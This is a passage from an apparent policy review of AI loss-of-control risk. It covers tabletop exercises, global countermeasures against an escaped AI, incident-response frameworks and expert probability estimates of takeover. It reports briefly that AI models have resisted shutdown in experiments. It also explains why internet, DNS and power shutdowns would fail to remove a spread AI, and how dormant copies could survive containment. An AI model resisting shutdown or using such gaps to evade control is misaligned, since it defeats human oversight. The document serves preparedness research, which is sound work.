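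The players also only partly resembled the people who would handle a real crisis. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of twelve had nine junior analysts and only one member with government experience.

### What exercises can establish

A crisis exercise can reveal real gaps in preparedness, whether or not the simulated crisis ever happens. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. It showed that officials were unsure which agency was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. Neither problem had been fixed when COVID-19 exposed both again a few months later.

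Robot Insurgency produced some findings that anyone can check outside the exercise. For example, all four groups noticed that they did not know how to shut down particular machines. To check this, one can ask which official has the list of shutdown procedures and who has tried them.

An exercise can test a plan only if somebody is trying to defeat it. In the American military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up the role in protest. A capable AI would be an opponent like Van Riper. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players get better tools, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, or ready-made plans to criticise.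 Those runs would be a harder test if an AI model played the rogue agents.

No exercise can show how likely its scenario is. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to reports that AI companies are rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophic attack they expect within a year. He says that in thirty years of debates about cybersecurity, the press has treated frightening scenarios, and the importance of the people worried by them, as evidence of the threat. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Robot Insurgency to show that a robot insurgency is coming, but it does not apply to the missing list of machines.

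Crisis exercises can show which gaps keep appearing, but they usually begin with a crisis, so running more of them would not show how often crises begin. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND has held ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. Canada's government co-hosted a full-day exercise whose findings CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes as preliminary.

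IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop that began more realistically, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. In a real crisis, officials would probably have to make decisions before getting the confirmation that players received in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

### Fighting an AI that has spread everywhere

The players' ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how well the most drastic options might work. It considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It also assumes the worst case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers, and is an imminent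 threat to people on a huge scale.

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. The pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it is strong, meaning above three quarters of its peak, over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it with a strong pulse would take

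15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Covering all of it would take 1,500 detonations, nearly as many as the number of warheads the United States keeps deployed. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

Even then, the pulse might do more harm to people than to the AI. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power lines are especially exposed. A metal building without windows reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. People could therefore lose their electricity, and with it their water and telephones, while many of the AI's computers survived and could restart when power returned. Other nuclear states would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might fire back. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for success may be extremely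 unlikely to hold at once.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably no more effective. Governments have done it within their own borders. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country went offline within about an hour and stayed that way for five days. Egypt had only a few providers, and all had to obey the government. The United States would have less control over a global shutdown, because most of the companies that run the internet's backbone are probably outside the country.

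The American government might have more success shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to reach websites, but an AI could still use the numbers because, as Vermeer notes, the naming system exists to solve a human problem.

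The remaining possibility is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. Any of these shutdowns would interrupt payments, public safety systems and industrial controls, but would leave the AI on the computers it already occupied. The people trying to remove it would then have to coordinate without the internet.

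The third option is to fight AI with AI. One kind of program would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge. But it would need to be independent enough to beat a capable opponent and restrained enough to stay under human control, which might be impossible.

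Programs of this kind can harm the people they are meant to protect. In August 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia, which broke into computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster exploited. Welchia spread so aggressively that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's, and in September it took down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. A program designed to exhaust computers would do far more damage to hospitals and banks that shared computers with the rogue AI.

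### Acting before it spreads

These conclusions apply to an AI that people have failed to stop for some time. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating one network from another, because they would not work everywhere at once. He thinks such measures would probably be better where people could identify the targets. They would be most useful against an AI that had just escaped and still depended on a few known sites.

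Closing one data centre would inconvenience its customers, but it would do much less harm than a long blackout across a continent, which would kill people. Even a local shutdown would need preparation, because large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running after someone cuts the power.

Whether local measures work depends mostly on how soon people notice the problem. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend regular training, protection for whistleblowers and rules requiring companies to report incidents. AISI quickly contained its own incident in July 2026,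 but it was running the test and presumably knew where to look.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) proposes different responses for different kinds of emergency. If an AI is actively resisting, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges should disconnect them, and a breaker that fails should leave them disconnected.

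| Severity | An AI that resists people | An accident among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutdown of networks and data centres | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

The framework also distinguishes containing an AI from getting rid of it. An AI might leave dormant copies that started again when people restored the networks, so lifting the restrictions too early would undo the containment. Replacing the equipment would be safest, but people who had gone weeks without it would be strongly tempted to switch it back on.

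Measures at the highest level could harm billions of people, and the framework says the threshold for using each level should roughly match the harm the measures would do. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what that would mean when officials were unsure. Suppose that shutting down a country's power would kill *C* people and that an AI takeover, if it was really happening and the shutdown would stop it, would kill *L*. The shutdown saves lives on average if the probability of that case is greater than

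*C* / *L*

If *C* is 10,000 and *L* is one million, officials should act when they think the probability is above 1%. If stockpiles of food and water, along with backup power for hospitals, reduced *C* to 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Preparation would therefore let officials act earlier and on weaker evidence. The framework makes a similar argument without the numbers, and adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected people to go through with a shutdown. But a lower threshold would also mean more false alarms, and an enemy could try to cause one.

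In October 2019, California's largest electricity company deliberately cut off nearly a million customers so that its lines would not start fires in high winds. People who depended on medical equipment at home had to find power elsewhere, and a transmission line that the company had left on still started a large fire. The company has since installed switches that let it cut off smaller areas. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted the same kind of selective shutdown for robots and vehicles.

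The framework also aims to make permanent loss of control harder to bring about. It draws on the argument, from other RAND work, that people need not outwit a superintelligent AI if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and power stations could have a manual shutdown that no software could override. The blog post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences that worked against a superintelligence would also protect people from a company or state that used an obedient one to seize power.

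An AI could still try to persuade whoever held the codes. The framework also leaves out detection, verification and most of the international coordination it would need, and it describes the line between circuit breakers and escalation as needing more work. These omissions are serious because a plan for the right response is of little use to officials who find out too late or cannot agree with other governments that anything is wrong.

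### Whether an escaped AI would be like a computer virus

People might never find every copy of an escaped AI. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* compares such an AI to computer viruses and worms, from the Morris worm of 1988 to WannaCry, which spread faster than people could unplug machines. The comparison can also be reassuring, because people have kept control of the systems that mattered without removing every copy of a worm. Conficker infected millions of computers from 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands ten years later. But technology companies and researchers had jointly blocked the web addresses its makers could use to send it instructions, and it did far less harm than many experts had feared.

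*What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares several published fictional scenarios about escaped AI. In one, the first AIs to escape are fairly unsophisticated, everyone knows about them, and they have only a minor effect on events.

But the Conficker worm could not generate new attacks when people repaired the flaws it used. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues have built an AI worm that generates a separate attack for each computer it targets and runs its AI model on the machines it has taken over, so repairing one flaw would not stop it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) objects that most warnings about AI in cyberspace concern a future misaligned superintelligence and overlook what existing AI could do.

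The harm the surviving copies could do would depend on the computers available to them. A weak model hidden on home computers might be a nuisance that people learned to live with, as they have with the Conficker worm. As long as the most capable models needed large data centres, they would be much harder to hide.

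## Estimates of how likely a permanent loss of control is

Crisis exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, so researchers have mostly had to ask people to estimate the probability. Estimates for AI range from almost zero to 99.99%. Part of the spread is real disagreement, but people also use the term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", for several different outcomes. Few surveys have asked directly about a permanent loss of control.

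### Recent surveys and panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its May and June 2026 survey. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

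| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who considered these two futures equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate about 6% by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

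Because the question is about deaths, it would not cover a takeover that left everyone alive. It would also include a disaster that killed a billion people, even if the survivors recovered completely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. They come from a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The experts put the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 9% if they took practical, affordable precautions.

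The difference arises mainly because Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold. They counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. They put authoritarian lock-in at the same level, although they concede that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points.

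A survey in February 2026 was more relevant to loss of control. Attendees at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work estimated how likely extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Many of these people presumably chose their work because they already thought the danger was serious, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

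Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 1% disempowerment. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. These answers are compatible with the other surveys, since someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry more about harm that is already happening.

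### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one version.

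| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

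The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but the median makes more sense for one who suspects that the extreme answers are careless.

Wording can matter far more than this. In a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart depending on how the researchers asked about existential risk from AI. They gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that wording doesn't affect their estimates.

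The risk estimates had hardly changed since the previous survey in 2022, although over the same fourteen months the expected date of human-level AI became 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question. These results are consistent because the two main versions of the risk question set no deadline. Still, earlier AI leaves less time for safety research, so one might have expected the risk estimates to rise.

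Two very different groups have since answered nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people surveyed just before an event on the subject at Harvard University. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers, almost all of which named loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their answer is hardly an independent opinion.

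### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| What would have to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
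| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

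The estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth steps. On the third, he expected developers to have trouble controlling what an AI aims at, but thought ordinary testing would expose many failures before release. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion-dollar disaster would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but fall far short of disempowering everyone. People might respond by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international bans. But he thought a world where things had already gone that wrong would be in serious trouble.

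Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the result, but some could raise it much more than others. Raising the sixth to 100% would increase the total only to 5.4%, while raising either the third or the fifth to 100% would increase it to about 13%. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain, which is much easier to defend now than it was in 2021, gets 9.9%. If they also think the third step is twice as likely as Carlsmith did, they get about 20%. If people would almost always regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster, so that the fifth step has a probability of only 5%, the total falls to 0.6%, leaving Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged.

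His own estimate also varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and optimistic and pessimistic choices for each step gave a range from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the answer too low, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a smaller product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if the twelve are the same six steps, each split in two. Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. In a world that had reached Carlsmith's fourth step, people would already have failed to act on several warnings, and a forecaster who forgets this will set the probability of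 the fifth step too low.

Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by redoing the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. He again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if some of the six premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. His figure excludes people using AI to take power for themselves, and most forms of gradual disempowerment, which don't require power-seeking AI.

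Carlsmith also thought his estimate might be too high, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed this one with were already worried.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether a long discussion would bring sceptics and concerned experts closer together, as it should if they disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments. A forecasting tournament in 2022 had left superforecasters and AI experts far apart. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts read, forecast and argued online and in video calls. The project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and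 the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

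The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

The concerned group expected AI to surpass people in everything that mattered much earlier than the sceptics did, and thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals that led to human extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

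Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But knowing the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5. In early 2026, METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a robust one, which falls somewhere between yes and no.

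The debate's definition of catastrophe may exaggerate how far apart the sides were on control. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It did not cover a future in which a large human population lived comfortably but had no power. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not an estimate of permanent disempowerment. Their date of 2450 suggests that many of them expected AI to become the dominant force eventually, though not all participants would have regarded that as bad.

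The two groups' median estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low human wellbeing and the loss of half the population. The medians were then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

### What individual researchers have said

In 2019, Paul Christiano thought that people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe, but he has since become much more worried. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the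 very near term".

Christiano was more specific in a series of lectures in Toronto that November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his estimate for a single year. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, but he isn't committed to a constant rate.

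In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed a colleague who had resigned over the danger of AI, and said that people at Anthropic sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity. He put the chance of extinction at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to the radio station Gaydio.

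Other well-known figures are even further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the most prominent sceptics, calls any such number a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. He largely agrees with LeCun that such numbers are guesses, and told CNN that people who give them are reporting a gut feeling.

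People inside AI companies know things that outsiders do not, and Christiano and Hubinger have both worked on alignment for years. But some people saw Hubinger's post as marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares. Insiders have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

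### Why the figures are hard to compare

The last column of this table shows whether each estimate would include a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control.

| Estimate for AI | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Includes comfortable disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, if progress is rapid | 10% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | No |
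| Saeri and colleagues, misaligned AI | About 17% | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | Possibly |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, citing Metaculus | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | No |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, general wording | 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Yes, if severe |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later above 10% | Disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |
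| Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12% and 20% | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | No |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Death of all humans | About 2036 | No |
| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | Next year | Yes |

A lower estimate can imply a higher annual risk if it covers a shorter period. If the risk is constant, the concerned group's 20% over 77 years is about 0.3% a year, while Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, more than three times as high. But this conversion is doubtful, since many people expect most of the danger to come within a few years of the first superintelligent AI.

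The surveys ask different people as well as different questions. AI researchers, superforecasters and specialists in existential risk have different expertise, and none of them has a past AI takeover to study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot. Greater familiarity goes with greater concern in the AI Impacts data too, where people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. The arguments may persuade those who study them, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and a single survey cannot establish which.

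### Whether to use such numbers at all

Critics say that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Weather forecasters can improve by checking their predictions against the next day's weather, but a permanent loss of control can happen at most once, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from.

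Forecasters can at least test themselves on related questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one of the problems. A single result cannot show who forecasts well, and skill at predicting what AI can do may not carry over to predicting whether people can control it. But a forecaster repeatedly surprised by AI's progress would have good reason to doubt a risk estimate that assumed slow progress.

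Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought vague words were worse. Two people can agree that a risk is "significant" when one means 1% and the other 50%, and they may never notice the difference. Estimating each step separately also shows where people disagree. Two people might both arrive at 5%, one because they think alignment will probably be easy and the other because they think people would probably recover from a failure, and they would want governments to fund different things.

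Some decisions do not need an accurate figure. One participant in the 2023 debate argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, if it referred entirely to extinction, would mean nearly ten million deaths on average at today's population. This arithmetic is only as reliable as the evidence for the probability, because if someone assigned a one-in-a-million chance to an imaginary danger, preventing it would count as saving about 8,000 lives.

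## How AI is ranked against other existential risks

Governments and charities have limited money and attention, so they need to know how a permanent loss of control over AI compares with nuclear war, pandemics and other existential risks. Some researchers rank AI first and others rank it much lower, mainly because they measure different outcomes over different periods.

### The main rankings

Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford answered one of the earliest surveys to cover several of these risks. Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020, and the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on the subject in 2022. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six hazards without ranking them by probability.

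| Source | Method | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change | Natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Survey, medians | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | Not asked | 0.05% (pandemics only) |
| Ord, 2020 | One person's judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | About 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters' medians | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | Not asked | 0.05% (without disease) |
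| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters' medians | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | Not asked | Below 0.01% (without disease) |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Review of published research | Change in risk over the next decade | Increasing | Increasing (all pandemics) | Increasing | Increasing | Constant or falling |

AI ranks highest in three of the four rows that give probabilities. In the other row, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

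### Ord's estimates and his later revisions

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so the figure for AI includes permanent disempowerment. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers only "show the right order of magnitude". The estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by a factor of three, which is too little to show which risk is greater, but the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is too large to be explained by rounding.

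In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord declined to offer new risk estimates because none had changed much. He did think the existential risk from climate change had fallen, since most of it came from extreme warming, which now looked less likely. The world was no longer heading for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

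He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and has since expired. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear danger, had also left the field.

The changes in pandemic risk were mixed. Companies had several COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year, much faster than experts expected, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

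Ord also found the outlook for AI mixed. Technology companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Language models had been trained on a great deal of text about human values and were not agents by nature, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020. He suggested that their abilities might level off near those of the best people, since they learned from human writing. Both reassurances look weaker now that companies have turned language models into agents and OpenAI's models have solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

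### Experts and superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast the main risks, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and argued about their answers in teams. Prizes for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate participants, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore tried paying bonuses to people who gave persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

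The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, explains that the two groups should have converged, since the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the forecasting skill, but they did not.

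| By 2100 | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The experts ranked AI first as a cause of both catastrophe and extinction. But specialists in AI supplied the experts' figures for AI, and specialists in nuclear weapons supplied those for nuclear war, so the order partly depends on which profession worries more. The same superforecasters assessed both risks. They thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, but AI was more likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figure for each risk by their catastrophe figure suggests that they expected about one in five AI catastrophes to lead to extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear wars.

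The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out. Several participants later said that written comments between mostly anonymous teammates were a poor way to change anyone's mind about complicated questions.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect the worst may therefore partly explain why participants' estimates differed. That tendency would affect the size of a person's estimates more than their order, which is a reason to trust the rankings slightly more than the probabilities.

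By September 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across questions of all kinds, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did well held no particular view about long-term risk. The results give good reason to expect faster progress than the superforecasters did in 2022, but they do not show which group was right about the danger.

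### RAND's review of six hazards

The US Congress ordered RAND's review in a 2022 law. The review covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Global existential risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the law's definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction. Willis and colleagues looked more widely, at deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of societies and the loss of human capabilities, and discussed the possibility that AI could disempower humanity.

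Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not ranking the hazards by probability. For several hazards, the evidence was too thin to support a reliable estimate. The hazards also arise in very different ways. Supervolcanoes follow natural processes that have left traces in rock, people have lived with pandemics and nuclear weapons for a long time, and advanced AI is new. The researchers thought that giving each hazard a single probability would obscure more than it revealed, so they asked what could happen, how well scientists understood it and what anyone could do about it.

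The researchers rated the evidence on AI risk as poor. They found little data and little rigorous modelling, and placed misaligned AI among the least understood dangers that could affect the whole world. They listed the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but wrote that the uncertainty was too great to judge the change with any confidence.

They were more definite about takeover. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, and considered the chance over a century unknowable. They searched research databases for work published up to 2023. Since then, AI models have broken into a hardened simulated network without help, and some have resisted shutdown in experiments. These results are evidence about some of the abilities and behaviour a takeover would require, but nobody has comparable evidence that a takeover would succeed or last.

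### Official registers and other lists

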